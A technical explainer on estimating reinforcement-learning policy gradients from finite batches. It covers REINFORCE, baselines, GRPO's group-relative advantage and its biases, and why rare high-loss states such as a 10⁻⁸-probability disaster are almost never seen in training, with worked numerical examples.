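# Estimating a reward gradient from finite training data when rare and unsampled states matter

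## Background: what training optimises and what it is meant to optimise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make decisions by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers have applied reinforcement learning to games, robots and communication networks, and it is now a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

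Training optimises a model's average score over a finite sample of attempts. The people who deploy the model want it to behave well in every situation it meets, but some of those situations, including the ones that matter most, may have appeared only once in training or not at all.

### States, actions and returns

Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the example of a drone that provides network coverage to people on the ground. The *state* is the situation in which the drone must act, including its position, its battery level and the users' locations. An *action* is what the drone does next, such as hovering or flying to a charging station. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and θ denotes its parameters, the numbers that can be adjusted. After each action the environment returns a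 new state and a number called the *reward*. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the sum of its rewards is its *return*.

The return matters because a good action can look bad at the time. Suppose the drone's battery is low. Staying above a crowd earns 5 points a minute for three minutes, and then the battery dies and the mission ends with 15 points. Leaving to recharge earns nothing for four minutes and then 4 points a minute for ten, which makes 40. (Many textbooks also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this is unnecessary for episodes of a known, fixed length, and the formulas below leave it out.)

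Returns vary from one episode to the next, so training aims at the *expected return*, the average over all the episodes that could happen, each weighted by its probability. That probability is a product:

P(episode) = P(first state) × P(each action, given the state) × P(each next state, given the state and action)

Training changes only the probabilities that the policy assigns to actions. The simulator, data set or test site the engineers chose determines the initial states and how the environment responds.

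Changing the policy also changes its *visitation distribution*, the share of time it spends in each state. For example, a drone that learns to recharge early stops entering states in which its battery is nearly flat.

### Prompt, answer, score

The same terms apply to language models. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) defines the state as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action as the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Appending a given token to a given state always produces the same next state. A checker scores the finished answer. For example, if the prompt asks for 17 × 24, the reward is 1 if the answer ends in 408 and 0 otherwise. Murphy also describes a coarser version, often easier to think about, in which the prompt is the only state and the whole answer is a single action.

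Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, points out that nobody observes a language model's visitation distribution exactly. Researchers approximate it by sampling text from the model and recording the partial texts produced along the way.

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) writes the expected reward as an average over prompts, where each prompt's value is the average reward over the answers the model might give to it. A rare event can therefore be an unusual prompt or an unusual answer to an ordinary prompt. A common training method samples about eight answers to each prompt, so a batch of 8,000 answers covers only about 1,000 prompts.

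### Three objectives and two gaps

Three quantities are easy to run together, because in casual speech all of them are "how well the policy does".

- The *deployment objective*, J_deploy(θ), is the expected true value of the policy's behaviour over the states it meets in use.
- The *training objective*, J_train(θ), is the expected reward over the distribution from which training episodes come.
- The *sample estimate*, Ĵ_n(θ), is the average reward over the n episodes that training actually drew.

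People care about J_deploy, but training uses only Ĵ_n. Each training step calculates from the sampled episodes which small change in θ would raise the average reward (the gradient), makes that change, and draws a fresh batch. Ĵ_n estimates J_train rather than J_deploy, and J_train can't be computed exactly for any sizeable system.

The distance from the estimate to the goal splits in two:

J_deploy − Ĵ_n = (J_deploy − J_train) + (J_train − Ĵ_n)

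The first bracket is the *distribution gap* and the second is the *sampling gap*. The equation is an identity, since J_train cancels, but the two gaps need different remedies. Suppose a policy has J_deploy = 0.70, J_train = 0.85 and Ĵ_n = 0.88. The estimate is too high by 0.18, of which 0.03 is sampling error and 0.15 is the difference between training and deployment. If the engineers hold the policy fixed and score more training episodes, the 0.03 shrinks towards zero and the 0.15 stays. The gaps can also have opposite signs and cancel, so an unlucky batch that averaged 0.70 would match the deployment value exactly, but only by coincidence.

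*The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) observes that training data almost never have the same distribution as the data a model meets in the real world, and that the best parameters for one are generally not the best for the other. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026) tested a controller that had been trained to manage computing resources under randomly drifting traffic, running it without retraining on other traffic patterns. The controller had no service-target violations on constant, periodic and ramping traffic, but violations rose to 13.7 on bursty traffic and 19.1 on flash traffic. Longer training on the same drifting traffic would have given a more precise estimate of the controller's average performance on that traffic, but it would not have supplied the missing heavy bursts.

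Traffic is only one thing that can change. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) list five components that can change: the starting states, what the system observes of its state, the mechanism that turns the policy into actions, the environment's responses, and the reward. None of the studies they mapped tested a change in the observations or the action mechanism. They also found that methods rank differently depending on which component changes, so a policy that performs well under one kind of change may fail under another.

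Training and deployment can differ in distribution even when they contain the same states. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a shift of this kind. Some levels of an environment test whether a policy pursues the true goal or a proxy that usually coincides with it. These levels have probability α in training and a larger probability β in deployment. If α = 0.001 and β = 0.5, a policy that fails all of them would lose almost nothing in J_train and a great deal in J_deploy.

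The boundary between the two gaps depends on what counts as the training distribution. Procgen, a widely used benchmark, generates video-game levels from random seeds. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the standard protocol, in which a policy trains on 200 fixed levels and is then tested on the full range. Although the 200 are a random sample of that range, every training episode uses one of them, so more episodes add no new levels. The shortfall in performance on the full range therefore counts here as part of the distribution gap, and reducing it requires training on more levels.

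### Measured reward in place of true value

The two brackets do not separately show a third substitution, that of reward for true value. J_deploy measures true value, while J_train and Ĵ_n measure reward, which is the number the engineers were able to assign to an episode. The two can diverge, as in the story Murphy retells of a town in India that paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them, so the number of cobras rose along with the number of heads counted.

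How closely the reward matches the true value varies a lot by task. Mathematics with known answers and code with unit tests can be checked mechanically. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) deals with tasks where an exact reference answer is unavailable or insufficient, so the reward has to come from the prompt and the answer themselves. For many consequential decisions, no such reward can be exact. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, concedes in *low stakes alignment* that real differences in utility can't be computed, because the best decision may depend on facts that give no feedback for years. He is discussing the low-stakes setting, where only average behaviour matters because no small number of decisions can do much harm before retraining.

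Faulty rewards are a large subject of their own, so unless stated otherwise, we assume from here on that the reward equals the true value wherever anyone can measure it. This assumption is generous, but it isolates the problem of finite data, because even a perfect checker provides no information about an episode that never took place.

### Rare, missed and impossible states

Saying that the training data did not cover a state can mean different things. A *rare state* has a small but positive probability p under the training distribution. An *unsampled state* is absent from the data, either because it had positive probability but was not drawn or because its probability was zero.

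If a rare state appears in the sample, training has some evidence about it but usually gives it the wrong weight. A state that appears once in 1,000 episodes has a weight of one in a thousand in Ĵ_n, even if its true probability is one in a million. More episodes bring the weight closer to the true probability and show how the policy's different actions turn out in that state.

**The state is rare, and the sample missed it by chance.** If a state appears in each episode with probability p, then n independent episodes will all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For a state that appears in one episode in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 episodes will miss it about 37% of the time. More episodes of the same kind would fix this in principle, but the number needed is on the order of 1/p, which may not be feasible.

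If the training distribution gives a state probability zero, no number of further episodes will produce it. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) calls a state reachable if some sequence of actions leads to it with non-zero probability in the training environment, and unreachable otherwise. Its example of an unreachable state is a maze with a new background colour, since no move inside the maze can change the colour. The paper notes that a policy's behaviour in unreachable tasks "can be arbitrarily bad" even when the policy is right in every reachable state. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's most advanced models now train on a stored copy of the web. A state in which a live website changes in response to the model's request therefore cannot arise in training. OpenAI cut the connection deliberately,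 for safety, so a state's absence from training is not always an oversight.

The distinction between states that training missed and states it could never reach is clear in theory but blurry in practice. Under Weltevrede and colleagues' definition, a state is reachable if *some* sequence of actions leads to it. But the policy that collects the data may almost never take those actions, in which case more data from that policy is close to useless. A lemma in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), a method for training language models on data from mixed sources, makes this problem precise. Write p(x, y) for the probability that the objective gives to prompt x with answer y, and q(x, y) for its probability in the training data. Choose a number C of at least 1 and call the pair covered if p ≤ Cq. The lemma's bound lets errors on covered pairs grow by a factor of C and treats the remaining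 probability as a separate residual. That residual includes both pairs that training could never produce and pairs that it produced too rarely. If a pair is a thousand times rarer in training than in the objective, raising C to 1,000 covers it but makes the bound a thousand times looser, whereas an uncovered pair with q = 0 stays uncovered at any C.

Statisticians can estimate how many states a sample missed by chance from the number of states it contains only once or twice. If many states appear exactly once, there are probably others that have not appeared yet. *StateCraft* (2026) applies this method to recorded interactions with a generated file system. The training data held 5,615 distinct states, of which 890 appeared once and 530 twice. The estimate adds 890² / (2 × 530), or about 747 unseen states, for a total near 6,362 and a coverage of about 88%. A separate measure, of how much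 of the complete file system the exploration had covered, fell from 63% at the top level of folders to about 1% at the seventh. These figures can both be right because the 88% concerns the states that this way of collecting data tends to produce. *StateCraft* states explicitly that it does not establish coverage of everything reachable.

### The running example

The running example is a hypothetical policy that has a small probability of reaching a dangerous state in each episode. A safe action is available in that state, but the policy currently takes a wrong one and incurs an enormous penalty.

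| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability of the dangerous state, per episode | p = 10⁻⁸ |
| Loss when the policy acts wrongly there | 10⁹ |
| Reward in an ordinary episode | at most 1 |
| Episodes in each training batch | 10⁴ |
| Training updates, each with a fresh batch | 1,000 |
| Uses in deployment | 10⁹ a day |

Each use counts as one episode, and episodes are independent. The dangerous state has the same probability in training as in deployment, and if it occurs in training, the checker records the loss correctly. The example therefore has no distribution gap and no faulty reward, so any problem must come from the sampling gap.

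## Estimating the gradient of expected reward from a batch

Each training update follows an estimate of the gradient of J_train(θ), which measures how expected reward changes with each parameter. The average return of n recorded episodes is a fixed number, so it can't be differentiated with respect to θ. But θ affects how likely each episode is, and differentiating those probabilities gives a way to estimate the gradient from the same episodes.

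### The score-function identity

Write τ for an episode, R(τ) for its return and P_θ(τ) for its probability under the policy with parameters θ. The expected return is a weighted sum over episodes:

J_train(θ) = Σ_τ P_θ(τ) R(τ)

Changing θ changes how probable an episode is, but not the return it earns once it has happened. The gradient, written ∇, therefore acts only on the probabilities:

∇J_train(θ) = Σ_τ R(τ) ∇P_θ(τ)

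Sampling can't estimate this sum yet, because ∇P_θ(τ) is not a probability. (It can be negative, and over all episodes it adds up to zero.) The way round this is that the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log P = ∇P / P, so ∇P = P ∇log P. Substituting gives

∇J_train(θ) = Σ_τ P_θ(τ) R(τ) ∇log P_θ(τ) = E[R(τ) ∇log P_θ(τ)]

The weights are probabilities again, so the gradient is an expectation, and we can estimate it by averaging over sampled episodes. Statisticians call ∇log P the *score function*, but "score" here doesn't mean reward.

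The logarithm turns the product formula for an episode's probability into a sum:

log P_θ(τ) = log P(s_0) + Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | s_t) + Σ_t log P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The terms for the first state and for the environment's responses do not contain θ, so their gradients are zero and only the policy's term remains. The method therefore needs no model of the environment. The drone's engineers don't have to know how a crowd moves or how wind drains a battery. They need only the log-probability of each action, which the policy network already computes, and the return at the end. They don't need a formula for the reward either. The identity doesn't use the reward's derivative, so the reward can come from a unit test that returns pass or fail, which has no useful derivative.

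Averaging over n sampled episodes gives the REINFORCE estimator, which dates from 1992:

ĝ_n = (1/n) Σ_i R(τ_i) Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t), where the inner sum runs over the steps of episode i

Yuan, Gower and Lazaric (2022) derive the estimator this way in *A general sample complexity analysis of vanilla policy gradient*. They add a common refinement, which is to weight each action only by the rewards that follow it. An action cannot affect earlier rewards, so leaving them out removes some noise without changing the expectation.

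### An example with two actions

Suppose each episode consists of one decision, where action A earns a reward of 5 and action B earns 3. A single parameter θ sets the policy's probability of choosing A to σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is currently 0.2.

Because everything here is known, we can calculate the gradient directly. The slope of σ at this point is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and moving probability from B to A raises expected reward by 2 per unit, so the gradient is 0.16 × 2 = 0.32.

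The score-function identity gives the same number using only sampled actions. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.8 for A and −0.2 for B. An episode with action A contributes 5 × 0.8 = 4, and one with action B contributes 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6. Weighting these contributions by the probability of each action gives 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32.

A batch of ten episodes with two A's and eight B's gives exactly 0.32. A batch with one A and nine B's gives −0.14, and following that estimate would make A, the better action, rarer. This happens because B earns a positive reward, so every episode with B raises B's probability. Each episode with A has a larger effect in the opposite direction, but a batch may contain too few of them to outweigh the episodes with B.

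### The policy gradient theorem

In longer episodes, an action matters both for its immediate reward and for the states it leads to. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and let V(s) be the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's own choice of action. The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The policy gradient theorem, in the form that Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, use, is

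∇J(θ) = Σ_s μ(s) Σ_a ∇π_θ(a | s) Q(s, a)

where μ(s) is the expected number of visits to state s in an episode. (Their version counts later visits for less, a point that matters below.) Changing θ also changes how often the policy visits each state, yet no derivative of μ appears. Q already includes the consequences of ending up somewhere else.

The formula becomes easy to read for a *tabular softmax* policy, which has a separate parameter θ_{s,a} for every action in every state and makes π(a | s) proportional to e^(θ_{s,a}). Raising θ_{s,a} raises the probability of action a and takes the difference from all the actions in proportion to their probabilities. Working through the derivative leaves

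∂J/∂θ_{s,a} = μ(s) × π(a | s) × A(s, a)

Replacing μ(s) with the visitation distribution changes the right-hand side only by a constant factor, the average episode length. In the two-action example, V is 3.4, so the advantage of A is 1.6 and the coordinate for A is 1 × 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32, as before.

Because the three factors multiply, the coordinate is zero if any of them is zero. A state that the policy never visits therefore contributes nothing of its own to the gradient, however bad the policy's action there would be. In a tabular policy, the parameters for that state do not change. In a neural network, states share parameters, so updates from other states may still change behaviour in the unvisited state. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that methods that use only the gradient must depend on coverage to some degree, even when the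 gradient is exact.

The batch estimate replaces μ(s) with visit counts from the batch, and for a rare state the two can be very different. In the running example, the dangerous state has a visitation of 10⁻⁸ and a loss of 10⁹. Their product is 10, so the exact gradient gives the state a lot of weight (as long as the policy sometimes takes the safe action), but an estimate from a batch that missed the state gives it none.

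### Baselines and the group-relative advantage

REINFORCE is noisy partly because it rewards every action with a positive return, including poor ones. The standard remedy is to subtract a number, the *baseline*, from the return before multiplying. This leaves the expected gradient alone as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled action, because the score function averages to zero:

Σ_a π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = Σ_a ∇π(a | s) = ∇(1) = 0

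The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients cancel. In the example, 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.2) = 0.

Subtracting V = 3.4 changes the contribution of an A episode from 4 to 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 and that of a B episode from −0.6 to (−0.4) × (−0.2) = 0.08, so both now have the correct sign.

| A's in a batch of ten | Probability | Estimate without a baseline | Estimate with baseline 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
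| 0 | 10.7% | −0.60 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 26.8% | −0.14 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 30.2% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 20.1% | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 8.8% | 1.24 | 0.56 |

The improvement depends on having the baseline, 3.4, which reflects the rewards of both actions. In a batch with no A, only the baseline shows that B is worse than average. One way to get the baseline is to train a second network, the critic, to predict V, but this takes a lot of compute for a large language model.

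Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which came out of the DeepSeekMath project in 2024, does without a critic. It samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. *Part I* (2025) gives the advantage of answer i, with reward r_i, as

Â_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token of the answer receives the same advantage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO usually draws many more answers per prompt than methods with a learned baseline, because an answer's advantage depends only on how it compares with the others in its group. When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect.

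*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version that omits the division and leaves each answer out of its own comparison group. It proves that this estimator is right on average, and that as G grows its error approaches that of an ideal algorithm with the true V as its baseline. GRPO includes the answer in its own average, which multiplies the advantages by (G − 1)/G. This is harmless because, as Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* shows, the two versions differ only by that constant, which the step size can absorb.

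Dividing by the standard deviation is a bigger change, because it affects some prompts more than others. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) works out the case of 16 answers scored 0 or 1. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1 if eight are correct, but √15, or about 3.87, if it is the only one, although its reward is the same. The division thus amplifies rare successes, including those that did not come from sound reasoning. The update also no longer follows the gradient of expected reward.

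How much this matters in practice is less clear. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that removing both this division and a division by answer length made a 1.5-billion-parameter model's wrong answers to mathematics problems substantially shorter. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found no clear gain from removing them. It attributes the improvement it did find to sampling every episode from the current policy, whereas GRPO normally uses some episodes from a slightly older one.

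### What "unbiased" promises

An estimator is unbiased if its average over all the batches that could have come up equals the true value. *Reducing Sampling Error in Policy Gradient Learning* (Hanna and Stone, 2019) defines an unbiased gradient estimate as one that would be correct on average if we repeatedly collected a batch and computed the gradient with the policy held fixed. In training, however, we collect one batch, change the policy, and never return to the old one.

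In the two-action example, REINFORCE is unbiased, but the table shows that about 38% of batches of ten give an estimate with the wrong sign. These errors come from ordinary sampling variation, and the formula gives no way to tell which batches have them. Unbiasedness means only that the estimate equals the true gradient on average across batches, so any single estimate may be far off.

A group's average reward is also only an estimate of the true expected reward. *CoRPO* (2025) notes that if the estimate's errors are roughly symmetric, the mean of the usual 4 to 16 answers falls below the true value about half the time. In those groups every advantage is too high. If rewards are graded and not just 0 or 1, an answer that scores below the true expected reward can receive a positive advantage, and training will make it more likely.

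The estimate also depends on which batches the average includes. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers only groups that contain both right and wrong answers, since the others cause no update. Suppose a model solves a prompt 10% of the time and draws groups of eight. About 43% of groups contain no correct answer. Among the mixed groups, the average score is about 0.18 instead of 0.10, so the baseline is too high and the advantages are on average too low. For easy prompts the bias is reversed, and dividing by the standard deviation does not remove it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, giving hard prompts more weight improved results on five mathematics benchmarks.

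This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' proof because the two results concern different questions. Groups with identical rewards have an estimated gradient of exactly zero, and the average over all groups is correct only if it includes those zeros. Yang and colleagues do not claim that the baseline is biased before the selection.

### How fast the error shrinks

If the n episodes in a batch are independent, the variance of the estimated gradient is proportional to 1/n. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is proportional to 1/√n, and halving it takes four times as many episodes.

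In the example, a single episode's contribution has a standard deviation of 1.84 without the baseline and 0.48 with it. Bringing the typical error down to a tenth of the true gradient takes about 3,300 episodes without the baseline and 225 with it. In both cases, the typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes.

Yuan and colleagues proved a general bound of this kind. If the score function is not too large on average, the variance is at most ν/n, where ν is a constant that grows with the square of the largest possible reward. The bound is reassuring for rewards between 0 and 1 but almost useless when a loss of 10⁹ is possible, since rare losses can dominate the variance. They also showed that on the order of 1/ε⁴ sampled steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to reach a policy whose true gradient is smaller than ε, though a policy with a small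 gradient is not necessarily good.

For the narrower task of estimating one gradient, Bastani (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Estimating the Policy Gradient for Nearly Deterministic Dynamical Systems*, compared three methods on systems such as robots, where the environment adds only a little noise of size σ. To get within ε of the true gradient with high probability:

- An estimate that uses a known model of the system needs about σ²/ε² samples.
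- An estimate that nudges each of the policy's d parameters in turn and measures the change in return needs about σ²d/ε⁴.
- An estimate based on the policy gradient theorem needs at most about 1/ε² and at least about 1/ε.

Only the policy gradient estimate still needs many samples as σ goes to zero, because without a model the policy has to randomise its own actions in order to compare them. Perturbing the parameters avoids this, but the factor d makes it impractical for a network with billions of parameters. All three results also leave out constants that can grow exponentially with episode length.

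With language models, the number n conceals a choice. If a batch has B prompts and G answers to each, Zhou and colleagues showed that the expected squared error is

(variation between prompts)/B + (variation between answers)/(B × G) + a smaller remainder

The earlier batch of 8,000 answers, with eight to each of 1,000 prompts, could instead have 64 to each of 125. The contribution from the answers would be the same, but the contribution from the prompts would be eight times larger. The remainder shrinks as G grows, so the best group size lies somewhere in between. For unusual prompts, the relevant sample size is B, the number of prompts, because even a thousand answers to one prompt don't show what happens on another.

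### The missing discount

The guarantees so far apply to the textbook estimator, but many widely used algorithms handle discounting differently. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t. The policy gradient theorem then requires the state at step t to have its contribution to the gradient weighted by γ^t as well. Practical algorithms usually discount the rewards inside Q but omit the weight on states.

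Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, asked whether the resulting update is at least the gradient of some other objective. In general it is not. Their counterexample has two decisions. The right choice in the first state, with probability σ(θ₁), leads to a second state, where the right choice, with probability σ(θ₂), earns 1. Writing σ′ for the slope of σ, the update without the weight has the components

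F₁ = γ σ′(θ₁) σ(θ₂) and F₂ = σ(θ₁) σ′(θ₂)

If this update were the gradient of a smooth function, differentiating F₁ by θ₂ would give the same result as differentiating F₂ by θ₁. The two derivatives are γ σ′(θ₁) σ′(θ₂) and σ′(θ₁) σ′(θ₂), which differ whenever γ is below 1, so the update is not the gradient of any objective.

The outcome is worse in a second example, where one parameter controls the policy in every state and γ = 0, so only immediate rewards count. In the first state, the good action earns 1 and the bad one −1. In the second, the good action earns −2 immediately and 100 later, while the bad action earns 2 immediately and −100 later. The good action maximises both the objective with γ = 0, which depends only on the first state, and the total return. But the update also gives the second state full weight and counts only the immediate rewards there, so it moves the policy steadily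 towards the bad action. Even without sampling error, both objectives end up at their lowest possible values, −1 for the objective with γ = 0 and −99 for the total return.

Nota and Thomas then reviewed the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library. All eight omitted the weight, and only one of the accompanying papers acknowledged the omission. In a revision of October 2026, they narrowed the theorem to the plain expected update under the current policy. It does not automatically extend to algorithms that reuse old data or add other terms.

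The mismatch seems to matter less in practice than these examples suggest. Wang and colleagues proved that with a separate parameter for every state and action, the unweighted update still converges to the best achievable value. Their proof makes the strong assumption that every relevant state has a positive probability of being the starting state. For more general policies, they showed that the error in the gradient's direction is at most proportional to 1 − γ. In their experiments with neural networks on three small control tasks, the weighted and unweighted updates generally became more similar as γ approached 1, and the unweighted update sometimes learned faster. There is no mismatch when γ = 1, as in the formulas here, or when a whole answer counts as one action.

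### A batch that looks like another policy's

The second departure from the textbook occurs even when the algorithm is implemented perfectly. Hanna and Stone point out that the actions in a finite batch almost never appear in exactly the proportions that the policy assigns to them. In one example, a policy in a grid moves down with probability 0.4 and up with probability 0.1, but the frequencies in the batch are 0.3 and 0.15. The REINFORCE estimate from that batch is the exact gradient calculation with the batch's frequencies in place of the policy's probabilities.

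The policy gives the true probability of each action, so Hanna and Stone fit a second policy to the batch and multiply each action's contribution by its true probability divided by its fitted one. This is importance sampling, even though the batch was sampled from the original policy. In the two-action example, a batch with one A in ten episodes gives A a frequency of 0.1 instead of 0.2. The correction doubles the weight of the episode with A, multiplies the weight of the others by 0.8/0.9, and changes the estimate from −0.14 to exactly 0.32.

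If every action has appeared in every sampled state, and the estimated returns do not depend on the batch, the correction removes all the variance from the choice of actions. Hanna and Stone tested it on a small grid, a car climbing a hill, a simple moving system and a pole balanced on a cart. Learning was faster in all four, though on the pole task the uncorrected method eventually caught up with one version of the correction. The last two tasks violated all the assumptions of the proof. Fitting the policy to separate data, instead of the batch used for the gradient, made learning worse than using no correction.

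The method can't correct for an action that never appeared in the batch. If all ten episodes took action B, there is no A episode to weight more heavily, and the corrected estimate is −0.48, which still has the wrong sign. The method also can't correct the frequencies of the states, including rare states missing from the batch, because those frequencies depend on the environment's unknown probabilities.

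### Repeated passes over the same prompts

Language-model training usually draws its prompts from a fixed collection and goes through it more than once, whereas in the theory each prompt is a fresh draw from an underlying distribution. Zhou and colleagues mention in a footnote that this distribution is unknown, that a finite set of prompts normally replaces it, and that their guarantees then hold only for that set.

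Suppose a company collects 10,000 prompts from its users, and one user in 50,000 asks about a dangerous combination of medicines. The collection has an 82% chance of containing no such prompt. If it contains one, that prompt has a weight of 1 in 10,000, five times its real frequency. Each further pass produces new answers to the same 10,000 prompts, so the estimate of the average reward *on those prompts* becomes more precise. If training converges to an optimum, it is the optimum for the collection, in which the question about medicines is either absent or overweighted.

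The shortfall on the wider distribution is part of the distribution gap, as with the 200 fixed levels in Procgen. The square-root rule still applies, but to the number of distinct prompts rather than episodes. With one answer drawn per prompt on each pass, a hundred passes over 10,000 prompts yield a million episodes, but the error from the choice of prompts is still that of a sample of 10,000.

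## Rare states with large losses

In the running example, a loss of 10⁹ with probability 10⁻⁸ reduces the policy's average reward by 10 per episode, while an ordinary episode earns at most 1. The exact training objective is therefore at most −9, and anyone who could compute it would want to change the policy. However, the people training it are very unlikely to discover the problem from their batches.

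### A batch, a training run and a day of use

A batch of 10,000 independent episodes contains no instance of the dangerous state with probability (1 − 10⁻⁸)^10,000, or about 0.9999. For the whole training run of 1,000 batches, or 10⁷ episodes, that probability is still about 0.90, because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np) when p is small, and here np = 0.1. So about nine in ten training runs contain no example of the loss. In deployment, at 10⁹ uses a day, the policy encounters the state about ten times on the first day.

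About one batch in 10,000 contains the state. In that batch the disastrous episode has a weight of 1 in 10⁴ instead of 1 in 10⁸, so it contributes −10⁹/10⁴ = −100,000 to the average return, which is 10,000 times the correct contribution of −10. Averaging over all possible batches gives the correct value, 0.9999 × 0 + 0.0001 × (−100,000) = −10, so the estimator is unbiased even though no single batch produces an estimate near −10.

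The gradient has the same problem. Suppose the policy takes the safe action one time in ten when it reaches the state. The tabular formula μ(s) × π(a | s) × A(s, a) then gives the safe action's parameter an exact gradient of 10⁻⁸ × 0.1 × (0.9 × 10⁹) = 0.9. The REINFORCE estimate is 0 in almost every batch, and about 10,000 in a batch where the policy reached the state and chose wrongly. In a tabular policy, a jump of that size would affect only that one state, but a neural network shares parameters across states, so a step 10,000 times too long can ruin its behaviour in other states.

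GRPO avoids the jump, but it also discards the size of the loss, which is the reason to care about such a rare state. If one answer in a group of 16 loses 10⁹ and the other 15 earn 1, the bad answer's advantage is −√15, equal in size and opposite in sign to what a lone correct answer receives. It would get the same advantage if it had scored 0.

A smaller step size doesn't solve the problem either. *Safe Start* (Lam and Meesena, 2026) used gradient steps to find an extreme quantile of the normal distribution, a value that a random draw very rarely exceeds. Starting from 0, a step size of 10⁻⁵ made very slow progress, 10⁻⁴ overshot to about 5.4 and slowly came back, and 10⁻³ or more went beyond the plotted range. This happened even with a sampling method that reduces noise. Starting from a cautious value avoided both the slow progress and the overshooting, but only in combination with the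 noise-reducing method. Ordinary sampling from the same start needed batches 10,000 times larger to be equally stable.

### Relative error

For a rare event with probability p, the useful measure of accuracy is the error relative to p. If p is 10⁻⁸, an estimate that is off by 10⁻⁶ is useless because the error is 100 times p.

Suppose the event occurs in k of n episodes, and we estimate p by k/n. Each episode counts as 1 with probability p and otherwise as 0, so its variance is p(1 − p), and the standard deviation of k/n is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives

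relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, derive this formula for structures such as bridges under random earthquake loads. They point out that the error depends only on np, the expected number of occurrences, and not on the number of variables or the shape of the failure region. Reaching a relative error of δ therefore takes 1/(pδ²) episodes, or 100/p episodes for a 10% error.

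| Episodes of one fixed policy | Expected occurrences | Probability of seeing none | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ (one batch) | 0.0001 | 99.99% | 10,000% |
| 10⁷ (as many as the training run) | 0.1 | 90% | 316% |
| 10⁸ | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 10⁹ (one day of use) | 10 | 0.005% | 32% |
| 10¹⁰ | 100 | practically zero | 10% |

Measuring the failure rate with a typical error of 10% would thus take a thousand times as many episodes as the whole training run, all with the same θ. Deployment would produce that many episodes in ten days, but they would include about a hundred disasters. Getting within 10% of the true rate 95% of the time would take nearly four times as many episodes.

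A better analysis of the same counts can't make up for a small sample. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves that if np tends to zero, the plain estimate k/n misses any fixed relative accuracy with probability tending to 1. Because k is a whole number, the estimate is either 0 or at least 1/n, and both are far from p in relative terms when n is much smaller than 1/p.

*Stochastic Simulation and Monte Carlo Method* (2025) uses ten million random draws to estimate a probability of one half with a relative error of about 0.04%. For an event with probability 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, the estimate is exactly 0 with up to 100,000 draws. It is still poor with one million and ten million draws, for which the formula predicts typical errors of 54% and 17%.

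### Why the penalty has to be so large

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argue that anyone who wants training to prevent rare accidents has to choose a loss like 10⁹, although such a number may look artificial. They consider a car learning to overtake. An episode with an accident earns −r, and every other episode earns between −1 and 1, depending on how well the manoeuvre went.

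If accidents have probability p and penalty r, they lower the expected reward by pr. Suppose a reckless policy gains 0.1 in average reward by completing more manoeuvres, but causes an accident once in a billion episodes. With r = 1,000, accidents lower its expected reward by only a millionth of a point, so training will favour the reckless policy. The penalty outweighs the gain only if r exceeds 10⁸. In general, r must be at least of order 1/p for the accident term to compete with ordinary rewards, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require r to be much larger than 1/p. Lam and Meesena find the same scale for the weight on a rare-event term. If the weight is well below 1/p, the event has a negligible effect on the optimisation, and if it is well above, the solution becomes extremely cautious.

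The large penalty then makes the return very noisy. The proof takes two steps. The average of R² is at least pr², because accidents alone contribute that much. The average of R can't be further from zero than pr + (1 − p). Since the variance is the average of R² minus the square of the average of R,

Var[R] ≥ pr² − (pr + (1 − p))²

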